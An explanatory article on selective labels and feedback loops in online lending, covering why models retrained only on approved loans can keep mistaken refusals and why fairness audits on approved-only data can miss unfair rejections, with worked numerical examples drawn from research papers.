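# Selective Labels and Feedback Loops in Online Lending: Do Fairness Interventions Still Work When Only Approved Applicants' Outcomes Are Seen?

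## How online lenders learn only from the loans they approve

In online lending, people apply for credit through a website or an app, and software makes most of the decision. The software uses a statistical model, built from records of past loans, to estimate how likely each new applicant is to repay. A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them, so the loan records it uses to build its next model include nobody it refused. This gap also affects checks of whether a model treats groups of applicants fairly, because several common fairness measures depend on whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

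Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some use fairness constraints, which limit how much a chosen measure may differ between groups and are built into a model's training or its cut-offs. Others try to infer the missing outcomes, or want lenders to approve some applicants the current model would refuse, to see whether they repay.

Upstart, an American company that runs a lending marketplace for banks and investors, reports in its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, that 91% of the loans on its platform in the second quarter of 2026 needed no human involvement from the company, and that 19.7% of rate inquiries turned into loans. The other four-fifths of inquiries came from people who either got no offer or did not accept one, so 80% is not a refusal rate. In both cases, Upstart has no loan whose repayment it can follow.

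### From application to retraining

Suppose a woman applies online for a $5,000 loan. Her form and credit file show her income, her debts, how long she has held her job, and whether she has missed payments before. The lender's current model uses these recorded features to estimate the probability that she will repay, which comes to 87%.

The lender then compares that number with a cut-off. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) explains where a sensible cut-off lies. The lender gains 1 − *c* from a repaid loan, loses *c* on a default, and gets nothing from a refusal, where *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the lender's economics. Lending to someone who repays with probability *p* is then worth *p*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* − *c* on average, so the lender should approve whenever *p* is at least *c*. If a repaid $5,000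 loan earns $500 and a default loses $4,500, *c* is 0.9. At 87%, the woman falls just short, and lending to her would lose $150 on average.

A threshold rule approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off and nobody below it. If the estimated probabilities of repayment were exactly right, no other policy would earn the lender more. But suppose the lender refuses an applicant because it estimates that she has an 87% chance of repaying. That estimate may be poor for people like her, and her true chance might be 94%. The lender won't find out from her, because she has no loan to repay.

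If she had scored 93%, the lender would have started to collect data on her payments. Full repayment takes years (three-year and five-year terms are the most popular on Upstart's platform, according to its *2025 Access to Credit Report*), so a lender that wants to update its model within months has to use the payments that borrowers have made or missed so far. The loan's features and outcome go into the lender's approved-only data, which contains the records of past loans with known outcomes and leaves out everyone the lender refused. The lender then fits a new model to those records and uses it to assess the next applications.

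Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe the cycle in five steps. First, the lender deploys a model. Second, a population of applicants arrives, possibly changed by the model. Third, the lender observes their features, computes their scores and compares these with the cut-off. Fourth, it observes repayment only for the applicants who clear the cut-off. Fifth, it moves on to the next model. The features of refused applicants stay on file, and most attempts to fill in the missing repayment outcomes start from them.

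A lender learns that it approved the wrong applicant when the loan defaults, but it cannot tell which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot measure what those refusals cost it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) builds this into one of its models of a lender by setting the cost of every refusal to zero, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

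Testing a model on data held back from its training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not help much here either. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank whose online platform receives thousands of applications a day, most of them for under $1,000. The bank automatically approves applications that score above a cut-off and runs standard fairness checks on held-back data. But the held-back loans come from the same approved applicants as the training loans, so the checks, like the training, leave out rejected applicants.

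### Selective labels

In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome a model has to predict. Labels are selective when the records contain them only for cases that received a particular decision. In lending, the label is repayment, and lenders see it only for approved applicants. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Credit scorers had known about the problem long before, and their term "reject inference" refers to methods that estimate how refused applicants would have repaid.

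Selective labels are common well beyond credit. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed a standard collection of datasets for testing fairness methods and found selection bias, the broader category that includes selective labels, in 85% of those tied to a concrete decision. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core problem as one of evaluation, because the data available for judging a new decision system come from the system one hopes to improve. In lending, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites earlier research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented a credit model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

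A refused applicant never received the loan, so her repayment outcome may not exist, or it may exist but be hidden. Kilbertus and colleagues take the first view, in which the lender's decision determines whether an outcome exists. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo note in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) that their mathematics works under either view. Saying that a refused applicant "would repay" means that she would have repaid the loan she asked for on the terms the lender would have given her. A lender makes the same kind of hypothetical judgment every time it scores a new applicant.

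A large volume of data doesn't close the gap. Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 100 million repayment events in the company's training data, but a person whom no lender has ever approved contributes none of them. Data from other lenders can fill part of the gap. At the end of 2025, Upstart added past applicants who had never borrowed through it by matching their applications to similar loans they had taken elsewhere. The company reports that the gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won. It gives no baseline for that ratio, and "not won" covers customers who preferred a rival as well as those Upstart refused. Still, such an uneven gain would be expected if the model had been weakest on the people missing from its records.

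### The data loop and the applicant loop

Lending decisions affect later lending decisions through at least two loops, which are easy to confuse. In the data loop, a model's approvals determine the data on which the lender trains its next model. In the applicant loop, lending decisions change applicants' finances and credit scores, and so change the later pool of applicants.

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted the loops in 24 papers on automated decisions by the part of the system that the decision changes. In their "ML model feedback loop", the decision changes the training data. This loop exists only where a case enters the training data if the answer was yes and is left out otherwise. A weather service that retrains on its own forecasts has no such loop, because it records the rain whatever it predicted. A lender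 does, because it observes repayment only on the loans it approves.

The applicant loop corresponds most closely to what Pagan and colleagues call the "feature feedback loop", in which a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. They distinguish this from changes in the person's actual circumstances, since a score can change when someone's ability to pay has not. In some scoring systems, merely receiving a loan might raise the score. The distinction is hard to maintain in lending, and the applicant loop as defined above includes both kinds of change. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues describe one loan that pays for professional training and leads to a raise, and another that becomes burdensome debt. Both borrowers may apply again later, the first as a better risk and the second as a worse one.

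Either loop can run without the other. A lender could retrain every month on a population whose finances never changed, and the data loop would still shape what it knew. Or it could keep one model for ten years without retraining, while its decisions kept changing the people who applied. Researchers have often studied one loop and assumed the other away. Kilbertus and colleagues hold the population fixed and study the data. Valdrighi and colleagues point out in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, which treats the loops together, that much of the work on changing populations assumes the lender sees every outcome. A result about one loop doesn't automatically carry over to the other, and a fairness constraint that works well in a study of changing credit scores may have relied on outcomes that no real lender sees.

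Pagan and colleagues describe other feedback loops in lending and similar settings. A lender may approve a risky applicant at a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, which seems to confirm the prediction that the applicant was risky. People from a group with a history of rejection may also stop applying. The paper's example of this is college admissions, but the mechanism is not specific to colleges.

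### Measures of fairness and the outcomes they need

*D* is 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 if it refuses. *Y* is 1 if the applicant repays, or would repay if approved, and 0 if the applicant defaults or would default. *G* is the applicant's group. Research on lending often uses three measures of fairness, which require very different data.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups:

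P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B)

The formula for demographic parity doesn't include repayment. A lender can compute both sides of it from application files on the day it makes its decisions, which is why Valdrighi and colleagues leave the measure out of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. But a lender could satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully in one group and approving people at random in the other.

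Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the applicants who would repay:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

To calculate either side of the equal opportunity comparison, one has to count everyone in the group who would repay and find the share who got a loan. That count includes refused applicants who would have repaid. Selective labels hide their number, so measuring equal opportunity requires outcomes for refused applicants.

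Accuracy parity requires the lender to be right equally often in each group:

P(*D* = *Y* | *G* = A) = P(*D* = *Y* | *G* = B)

A decision counts as right if the lender approved someone who repays or refused someone who would have defaulted. The lender can check whether an approval was right once the loan has run its course, but this measure too needs the outcomes of refused applicants, which the lender doesn't see.

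In practice, a fairness constraint usually allows some gap between groups, such as up to five percentage points. To calculate any of the three measures, a lender also needs to know each applicant's group, which it often doesn't. Upstart, for example, collects no demographic information from applicants and estimates race and ethnicity from surname and location. When groups are estimated, even the gap in approval rates is an estimate, although calculating it requires no repayment data.

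### Ignorable rejection and overlap

Whether approved loans can stand in for refused ones depends on two conditions. Writing *X* for the recorded features, ignorable rejection is the assumption that, among applicants with the same recorded features, refused and approved ones would repay at the same rate:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *D* = 0) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *D* = 1)

Statisticians also call outcomes under ignorable rejection "missing at random". If two applicants have identical incomes, debts and credit histories and only one is approved, the refusal gives no further information about the other. The assumption fails if the decision-maker knew something that is not in the file, for instance if a loan officer gathered from a phone call that the applicant was about to lose his job. Kilbertus and colleagues make this assumption, as do Valdrighi and colleagues in *Long-term Fairness with Selective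 Labels*. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method for cases in which it fails, since judges see things in a courtroom that are not recorded in the data.

Overlap is the condition that every kind of applicant had some chance of being approved in the past:

P(*D* = 1 | *X* = *x*) > 0 for every *x* found among applicants

A formula from Kilbertus and colleagues shows why both conditions matter. Under ignorable rejection, the share of approved-only data made up of applicants with features *x* and outcome *y* is proportional to

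P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*) × P(*D* = 1 | *X* = *x*) × P(*X* = *x*)

The first factor is the true repayment behavior of such applicants, which past decisions have not distorted. Those decisions have distorted the mix of borrowers in the lender's records. Suppose 1,000 salaried and 1,000 self-employed people applied, and the lender approved 80% of the former and 10% of the latter. Its records hold 800 salaried borrowers and 100 self-employed ones, but if it knows those approval rates, it can count each self-employed borrower ten times and each salaried one 1.25 times to recover the original balance. The estimate for the self-employed will be imprecise because it rests on only 100 people. Had the lender approved 0% of the self-employed, the middle factor would be zero and the records would contain no self-employed borrowers to reweight. Kilbertus and colleagues imagine a racist initial policy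 that rejects a whole demographic group. The lender then has no repayment data about the group, and there is no guarantee that a model's predictions about its members will be accurate.

Automation tends to make ignorable rejection more plausible but reduce overlap. When software decides from the recorded features alone, ignorable rejection seems a safe assumption. But a strict threshold rule gives everyone below the cut-off an approval probability of zero, so overlap fails for the people the lender knows least about. Ignorable rejection still holds, but it can't be used to estimate their outcomes because no approved applicants have the same features. Human decision-makers tend to do the reverse. They use knowledge that isn't in the file, but they also disagree with one another, so similar people get different decisions. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues uses this disagreement among judges.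 A lender whose cut-off has moved over the years also has a little overlap, in the band of scores that it used to accept and now refuses.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and everyone it approves takes the loan. In group A, 700 applicants would repay if approved. The lender approves 600, and 540 of those repay. In group B, 600 would repay if approved. The lender approves 300, and 285 of those repay.

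| | Group A | Group B | Can the lender see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Approved | 600 | 300 | Yes |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 285 | Yes |
| Repayment rate among approved | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| Refused | 400 | 700 | Yes |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 160 | 315 | No |
| All who would repay | 700 | 600 | No |

Borrowers repaid 825 of the lender's 900 loans, or about 92%, and group B repaid at a higher rate than group A. Among all 2,000 applicants, only 65% would repay, and group A has the higher rate, at 70% compared with 60% for group B. Both sets of figures are correct, but the lender has only the first, which covers the applicants it approved.

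The lender cannot see that 160 of the applicants it refused in group A and 315 of those it refused in group B would have repaid, a total of 475 out of 1,100 refusals. It also cannot work these numbers out from its own repayment records without a further assumption. Those records are consistent with any number of the 400 people refused in group A being good payers, from none to all of them, so the total who would repay in that group could be anywhere from 540 to 940. For group B, which had more refusals, the range is 285 to 985. When the lender retrains its model, it will use 600 loans from group A and 300 from group B, although the two groups submitted equal numbers of applications.

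## Why retraining on approved loans can preserve a lender's mistakes

When a lender retrains its model only on approved loans, it can correct mistaken approvals because they appear in the data as defaults. Applicants it mistakenly refused have no repayment record, so retraining has no data to correct those refusals. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, call mistaken approvals self-correcting and mistaken refusals self-fulfilling.

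Take again the lender that gains $500 on a repaid loan, loses $4,500 on a default and sets its cut-off at 90%. Suppose its model estimates that 93% of taxi drivers will repay, when only 80% do, and that 87% of florists will repay, when 94% would. A hundred of each apply every month and, to keep things simple, the lender learns the outcomes within the month. It approves the taxi drivers, 20 of them default, and it loses $50,000. It then retrains the model and stops lending to taxi drivers. It also refuses the florists, forgoing $20,000 a month in profit. Because it never sees whether florists would have repaid, retraining doesn't correct its estimate for them unless loans to other people happen to raise it.

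By the third month, the lender's mistake about florists has cost it more than its mistake about taxi drivers. Researchers use "regret" to mean the gap between what a decision-maker earned and what the best rule would have earned. The regret over taxi drivers stops growing at $50,000, while the regret over florists, which never appears in the accounts, grows for as long as the lender stays in business.

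### When approved-only data are good enough

Approved-only data don't always mislead. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2019) compares two versions of logistic regression, the standard model in credit scoring. A lender fits one version to its approved loans and would fit the other to all applicants if it knew all their outcomes. The two versions converge as applications accumulate, provided that rejection is ignorable and the model is correctly specified, meaning that its formula can represent the true relation between the recorded features and repayment. Under those conditions, the lender loses only some precision by using approved loans alone.

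Ehrhardt and colleagues add that models are rarely correctly specified in practice. Suppose the chance of repayment rises steeply with income up to $40,000 a year and then levels off. A lender that approves only people earning more than $40,000 will see little relationship between income and repayment in its records. A straight line fitted to those records will describe approved applicants well, but it will overestimate the chance of repayment for rejected applicants, giving someone earning $20,000 almost the same chance as someone earning $60,000.

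When every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, a condition called overlap, the lender can reweight its loans to restore the original mix of applicants. Even if its formula is wrong, the weighted fit then converges on the one it would have got from all applicants. Ehrhardt and colleagues, some of whom worked at the consumer-lending arm of the French bank Crédit Agricole, say that this fails in practice because lenders never approve some kinds of applicant, such as students and the unemployed. The lender has to rely on its formula for those applicants.

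When rejection is not ignorable, neither a correct formula nor overlap is enough. Suppose loan officers meet self-employed applicants and approve only those whose businesses look sound. If those borrowers repay 95% of the time, a model fitted to their loans will predict about a 95% chance of repayment for every self-employed applicant, including those the officers would have rejected. If the lender then replaces its officers with the model, it will make bad loans, although the defaults will at least expose the error. Officers who approve risky applicants as a favor would cause the opposite error. The model would overestimate the risk associated with the features those borrowers share and reject other applicants who have them.

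How often rejection is ignorable depends on the lender. Ehrhardt and colleagues think it usually isn't, because customer advisers use information that is not in the file. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) judge that data from Monedo, a German online lender that had fully automated its approvals, come closer to ignorable rejection. They point out that automation doesn't guarantee this, because a lender may have to drop a feature its old model used after a new privacy rule or a change of data provider. Past rejections would then depend on information the new model doesn't have.

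Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated what happens when rejection is ignorable but overlap fails. Their simulated lender approved the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, added their outcomes to its data, retrained its model and repeated the process. For one feature, the data contained no approved applicants with values between −3 and 1, although that range was the most common among applicants. The lender's model, built from decision trees, improved as loans accumulated, but it stayed worse than a comparison model trained on every applicant's outcome. Averaged over 100 runs, the default rate among the applicants the lender's model ranked safest was about six percentage points higher than among those the comparison model ranked safest. The damage was greater when the lender approved a smaller share of applicants.

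The lender could not have found this out from its own loans. Among the applicants the model ranked safest, the default rate was 1.4% in a test on past approvals but 21% in a fresh sample of all applicants. In this simulation, the model trained only on approved loans scored applicants too generously overall, so training on approved loans doesn't always make a lender stricter. It makes the lender misjudge people it hasn't lent to, and whether it overestimates or underestimates their risk depends on which borrowers it has seen.

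### An unlucky start

Even a lender that starts well can keep repeating its mistakes. In *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) consider a lender that has a correctly specified model and begins by approving a random sample of applicants. It then retrains after every round and approves everyone the latest model scores above the cut-off. They call this lender "greedy" because it never gives up expected profit to learn.

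In the theorem, a tenth of applicants share one set of features, and the lender cannot learn anything about them from the other nine-tenths. The starting sample includes *n*′ members of this group. The lender's estimate for the group is right on average but varies by chance, with a standard error of about 1/√*n*′ in the theorem's units. Suppose the group's true value is above the cut-off by a margin *τ* no larger than that standard error. The estimate then has a substantial chance of falling below the cut-off, between about 16% and 50% in the simplest version of the model. If it does, the lender refuses everyone in the group from then on and never gets the data that would correct the estimate. The expected loss grows in proportion to *τ* and to the number of rounds.

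Suppose that the random sample includes 100 self-employed applicants, whose true repayment rate is 92%, and that the cut-off is 90%. There is about an 18% chance that 89 or fewer of them repay, in which case the lender stops lending to self-employed people for good, although lending to them is profitable. If 96 had repaid instead, the lender would have kept approving them, and the next few hundred loans would have brought its estimate back toward 92%. Retraining therefore corrects chance errors only when they favor applicants.

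A lender is more likely to reject a creditworthy group by mistake if the group is small. A group with 25 members in the starting sample has twice the standard error of a group with 100, so its true repayment rate has to be further above the cut-off to give it the same protection against this mistake. Jiang and colleagues warn that this can systematically disadvantage minority groups, and it can happen without any prejudice on the lender's part. Approved-only data also contain many repaid loans and few defaults. A lender can correct this imbalance by giving defaults more weight, but that does not help a group that no longer enters the data. Jiang and colleagues reject the common belief that imbalance is the main problem with such data.

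The theorem is about groups near the cut-off. If the self-employed applicants had a true repayment rate of 97%, the chance that the lender would stop lending to them after 100 loans would be well under one in a thousand. Near the cut-off, each mistaken refusal costs the lender little, but an applicant with a 92% chance of repaying loses the whole loan.

### Rules that never reverse a refusal

Jiang and colleagues give their lender a random starting sample. Most lenders instead start from an existing rule. Kilbertus and colleagues ask whether a lender can recover if that rule was too strict.

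Suppose a lender has only approved applicants with credit scores above 700, but people who score between 620 and 700 would repay often enough to be profitable. The lender uses a million past loans to compare keeping the cut-off at 700 with lowering it to 620. Every borrower in the records scored above 700, so both rules approve all of them and the measured profit is the same. The lender can't learn that the lower cut-off would be more profitable by making another million loans under the current one, because those borrowers will all have scored above 700 too.

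Kilbertus and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the old rule refused some set of applicants who would have been profitable, at least one rule that looks optimal on the approved-only data is worse than the best rule available. They don't prove that every lender will choose the worse rule. A model might extend its curve below 700, get the shape about right and choose a cutoff near 620. But that result would come from the model's formula, because the data on approved loans can't show which of the two rules is better.

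Adding a fairness constraint doesn't remove the problem. In the proof, the lender maximizes its profit minus a penalty for unequal approval rates, and the worse rule can still look optimal. Kilbertus and colleagues calculate this penalty on approved-only data, but a lender could also include the people it refused, because demographic parity doesn't require repayment outcomes. That might lead the lender to prefer one cut-off to another based on how many people each approves in each group, but it would still have no evidence on whether they would repay.

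Kilbertus and colleagues then turn to repeated retraining. They call an update "non-exploring" if the new model approves nobody whom the old one would have refused. A lender that starts out stricter than the best rule has to reverse a refusal at some point in order to reach it. If *δ*ₜ is the largest chance that the update in round *t* reverses any refusal, then

P(the lender has the best rule in round *T*) ≤ *δ*₀ + *δ*₁ + … + *δ*_T

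If each update has a one in a thousand chance of reversing refusals, the lender has at most a 2% chance of reaching the best rule within 20 updates. If the chance is zero, the lender never reaches it. The bound is not informative when updates often reverse refusals, because at 10% per update it reaches 100% after ten updates.

So the result matters only for methods that seldom reverse a refusal. Kilbertus and colleagues name methods that change a model only where it makes errors on its training data, such as gradient-boosted trees. If every approved borrower has repaid, there are no errors to correct, and all the refusals stay in place. Every real loan book contains some defaults, so the model will change somewhat. But the only errors a lender can see are approved loans that defaulted, and correcting those will mostly make the lender more cautious.

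Logistic regression, by contrast, can reverse refusals below the old cut-off, because it fits a smooth curve that extends below it. But it still missed the best cut-off in two simulations by Kilbertus and colleagues, in which a lender with no fairness constraint repeatedly retrained a logistic model and applied a hard cut-off. In the first, the chance of repayment rose steadily with a single score, which should have made the best cut-off easy to find, yet the gap in approval rates between the two groups was larger than under the best rule. In the second, the profitable applicants fell into two separate bands of scores, and the lender settled on a cut-off that excluded the whole lower band. Exploring policies, which give every applicant some chance of approval, found the best cut-off in both simulations.

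### A new bank with FICO scores

Kilbertus and colleagues give a more realistic illustration using FICO credit scores. They imagine a new bank that can see applicants' scores, from 300 to 820, but doesn't know how likely people with each score are to repay. The bank breaks even when 70% of its loans are repaid. It starts cautiously, lending only to people above some high score. It then fits a logistic regression to their repayment data and from then on approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%.

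The researchers tried starting cut-offs from 500 to 800. For each one, they drew 10,000 scores from a population that was 80% white and 20% Black, using the known distribution of scores in each group. They chose a sample this large to rule out a shortage of data as the cause of the results. They then fitted the model to the loans the bank would have made and tested the resulting rule on a million simulated applicants.

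When the bank started with a cut-off score of 650 or higher, the rule it learned was nearly useless in terms of profit. Lower starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions. The likely reason is that most people with high scores repay, so a bank that lends only to them gets little data from the range where the repayment rate falls below 70%, which is where its cut-off should be. It has to use data from the flat part of the repayment curve to guess where the steep part begins. Lending to more people with high scores would give the bank a more precise estimate of the flat part, but it would still have to guess the rest of the curve.

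The banks with harsh starts also came close to demographic parity, a common measure of fairness, but they did so by making almost no use of the score. Each bank's final rule amounts to a single cut-off on the score, because the predicted chance of repaying moves in one direction as the score rises. White and Black applicants have very different score distributions, so a cut-off somewhere in the middle approves the two groups at different rates. The rates come together when the cut-off is so low that nearly everyone gets a loan, or so high that almost nobody does.

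Equal opportunity would not expose the problem either, because applicants who would repay get loans at nearly the same rate in both groups whether the bank approves almost everyone or almost nobody. An auditor who looked only at gaps between groups would prefer the useless rule to the profitable one. To tell which rule is useless, the auditor would have to look at how well the bank chooses its borrowers.

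The illustration covers one feature and one round of learning, so the 650 figure shouldn't be applied to real lenders. It does show that the damage depends heavily on how strict the first rule was. Starting with a low cut-off could reduce this damage, and in the simulation the lenient starts also produced a smaller gap in approval rates than the most profitable rule. Kilbertus and colleagues object that any hard cut-off, however low, refuses some people whose repayment the bank will never observe. A new bank also can't know in advance which cut-off is low enough.

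### When everyone would have repaid

Valdrighi and colleagues construct an extreme case in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Applicants have one feature, *x*, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. Every applicant would repay a loan. Their finances never change, so there is no applicant loop, and any harm comes from the data loop.

The lender's model has a single parameter, *θ*, which can take any value from 0 up to some maximum *B*. The predicted chance of repaying is

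σ(*θx*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θx*))

and the lender approves anyone for whom it is at least 50%. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, it would choose *θ* to minimize the usual measure of prediction error:

0.9 log(1 + e^*θ*) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−*θ*))

The slope of this expression is σ(*θ*) − 0.1. Since σ(*θ*) is at least 0.5 when *θ* is not negative, the error rises with *θ* and is smallest at *θ* = 0. The model then predicts 50% for everyone. This is a poor estimate for people who all repay, but it leads to the right decision because 50% is just enough for approval.

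Now suppose the lender starts with *θ* slightly above zero, say 0.01. Applicants with *x* = −1 get a predicted chance of 49.75%, and the lender refuses them all by a hair. Its approved-only data contain only applicants with *x* = 1, who all repaid, and the prediction error on those loans is

log(1 + e^(−*θ*))

This falls as *θ* rises, so retraining raises *θ* all the way to *B*. If *B* is 5, the predicted chance of repayment for the refused applicants drops from 49.75% to 0.7% in one step, even though the lender has received no new information about them. The lender keeps refusing 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and its records contain only repaid loans.

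The lender's parameter ends up a distance *B* from the right one. This is the full width of the permitted range, so retraining only on approved loans has produced the largest error the model allows. Valdrighi and colleagues use the example to motivate a retraining method that accounts for the worst plausible outcomes among refused applicants.

The example is contrived and doesn't show how often real lenders end up in this position. Rejection is ignorable here because the lender decides on *x* alone, but overlap fails. The formula is also wrong, because no value of *θ* can represent a population in which everyone repays. Adding a second parameter for the overall level of repayment would let the model get arbitrarily close to the truth, but the approved loans would still provide no reason to prefer that more accurate version to one that refuses the 90%.

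A few extra approvals would not be enough to correct the original model either. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, the lender approves the 100 with *x* = 1 and 9 chosen at random from the 900 with *x* = −1. All 109 repay. If the lender retrains with equal weight on each loan, the model will give applicants with *x* = −1 about an 8% chance of repaying, even though all nine repaid, because the other 100 loans outweigh them. If it instead counts each of the nine loans 100 times, to make up for the 1% chance of approval, *θ* returns to 0 and the lender approves everyone.

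## Why a fairness audit of approved loans can miss unfair rejections

A fairness audit may miss the mistaken refusals that retraining on approved loans can leave in place, because auditors often work from the same approved-only data. Checking the lender's current rule on this data will show perfect equal opportunity, however unfair its refusals are, because everyone in the data was approved. Testing a new model on past loans can measure a real gap between groups, but only among past borrowers, and the gap among all applicants may be quite different.

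### Checking the current rule

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay. Suppose an auditor takes everyone in the approved-only data who repaid and counts how many of them the lender approved. The answer is always all of them, because the data contain nobody else. Valdrighi and colleagues prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap is therefore zero for every lender:

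P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *D* = 1, *G* = A) − P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *D* = 1, *G* = B) = 1 − 1 = 0

The lender in the earlier worked example approved 540 of the 700 creditworthy applicants in group A (77%) and 285 of the 600 in group B (47.5%), a gap of almost 30 percentage points. An auditor with only the repayment records, which cover only approved applicants, would count 540 approvals out of 540 creditworthy applicants in group A and 285 out of 285 in group B, or 100% for both. A person might find 100% suspicious, but a program that checks only whether the gap is under five points would pass the lender.

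Accuracy parity compares how often the lender is right about each group, and the gap measured on approved loans alone can have the wrong sign. Among approved applicants, the lender was right about those who repaid, 90% in group A and 95% in group B, so it seems to judge group B better. Including rejected applicants, it was right about 780 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and only 670 of the 1,000 in group B. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a measured gap of zero doesn't establish that the true gap is zero. They also warn that an algorithm trained to shrink the measured gap may learn to do so in ways that hide the true one, for instance by picking borrowers so that repayment rates match across groups.

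An auditor could still compare approval rates, which don't depend on repayment. In the example these are 60% and 30%, a large enough difference to investigate. But this difference doesn't prove that the lender refused group B unfairly, because a smaller share of group B would repay. The repayment records can't prove it either. They are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 57% to 100% in group A and from 29% to 100% in group B, so either group could have the higher rate.

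In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that documents written to comply with AI rules may therefore leave out the cases that matter most. They also show that an auditor can sometimes reach a firm conclusion without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender approves 90 of every 100 applicants in some category, and 72 of the 90 default. The lender is wrong about at least 72 of the 100. If it refused the whole category, it would be wrong about at most 28, which are the 18 who repaid plus the ten it had refused, if they would all have repaid. If the category is equally common in both groups, and the lender approves it at the same rate in each, refusing everyone in it would be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in approval rates.

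This reasoning works because only ten outcomes are missing. If the lender had refused 90 of the 100 applicants, we could conclude very little from it. The method is therefore better at detecting careless approvals than unfair refusals.

### Testing a new model on past loans

Now suppose the lender wants to test a new model before using it. An auditor can score past borrowers with the new model and see which of them it would have refused. The new model will disagree with the old one about some people, so the approval rate among borrowers who repaid is no longer 100% by construction. If that rate is lower in one group than in the other, the lender can equalize the two rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group, a method that Hardt, Price and Srebro published in 2016.

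Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that this adjustment can leave a gap among all applicants, which they call residual unfairness. For example, the same lender might set the new model's cut-offs so that 80% of the borrowers who repaid in each group would get a loan. The new model might also approve 20% of the creditworthy people whom the old model refused, again in both groups.

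| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers who repaid | 540 | 285 |
| New model approves | 432 (80%) | 228 (80%) |
| Refused in the past, but would have repaid | 160 | 315 |
| New model approves | 32 (20%) | 63 (20%) |
| All who would repay | 700 | 600 |
| New model approves | 464 (66.3%) | 291 (48.5%) |

The auditor sees only the first two rows, where the new model treats the groups identically, and so finds no gap. Among all creditworthy applicants, however, the gap is 17.8 points. Group B does worse because the old model refused more than half of the group's creditworthy applicants, and the new model is much less likely to approve applicants like them.

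Kallus and Zhou give a formula for the remaining gap. For group A, let *F*_A(*θ*) be the share of past borrowers who repaid but whose scores are no higher than a cut-off *θ*. Let *H*_A(*θ*) be the same share among all creditworthy applicants in the group, and define

Δ_A(*θ*) = *F*_A(*θ*) − *H*_A(*θ*)

This is the amount an auditor must add to the approval rate measured on past borrowers to get the true rate for creditworthy applicants. In the example, Δ is −13.7 points for group A and −31.5 points for group B. The lender has chosen the cut-offs *θ*_A and *θ*_B to make the measured rates equal, so these cancel when the auditor subtracts one group's true rate from the other's. What remains is

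residual gap = Δ_A(*θ*_A) − Δ_B(*θ*_B)

or −13.7 + 31.5 = 17.8 points. A positive result means that group B is worse off.

The sign of Δ depends on how the old lender selected borrowers in each group. Kallus and Zhou describe a lender that gives one group more "benefit of the doubt", meaning it lends further down that group's range of scores. In the strong version of this condition, group A's creditworthy borrowers have lower scores overall than its creditworthy applicants as a group, while group B's have higher scores. Δ is then zero or positive for group A and zero or negative for group B, so no pair of adjusted cut-offs can leave group A worse off. If the differences hold at every score between 0 and 1, every adjusted rule disadvantages group B, except rules that approve everyone or nobody.

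Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that few lenders would meet the strong condition. A lender that wants to be repaid will prefer high scores in both groups, which makes Δ negative for both. Their weak condition allows for this and requires only that selection be more severe in group B. If every value of Δ_A over some range of scores exceeds every value of Δ_B over the same range, and both cut-offs fall within that range, group B ends up worse off. The example above meets the weak condition.

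### Correct scores, wrong mix of people

All of this can happen even if the new model judges everyone correctly. Suppose that in both groups, 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed applicants would repay, and that the model gives them exactly those scores. With a cut-off of 90%, it approves all salaried applicants and rejects all self-employed ones.

In group A, salaried people make up 90% of the borrowers who repaid and 90% of all creditworthy applicants. In group B, they make up 90% of the borrowers who repaid but only 50% of creditworthy applicants, because the old lender seldom approved self-employed people in that group. The auditor measures an approval rate of 90% for both groups, but the true rates among creditworthy applicants are 90% and 50%. Although every score is right, the audit is wrong about group B because it averages over the borrowers who repaid instead of all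 creditworthy applicants.

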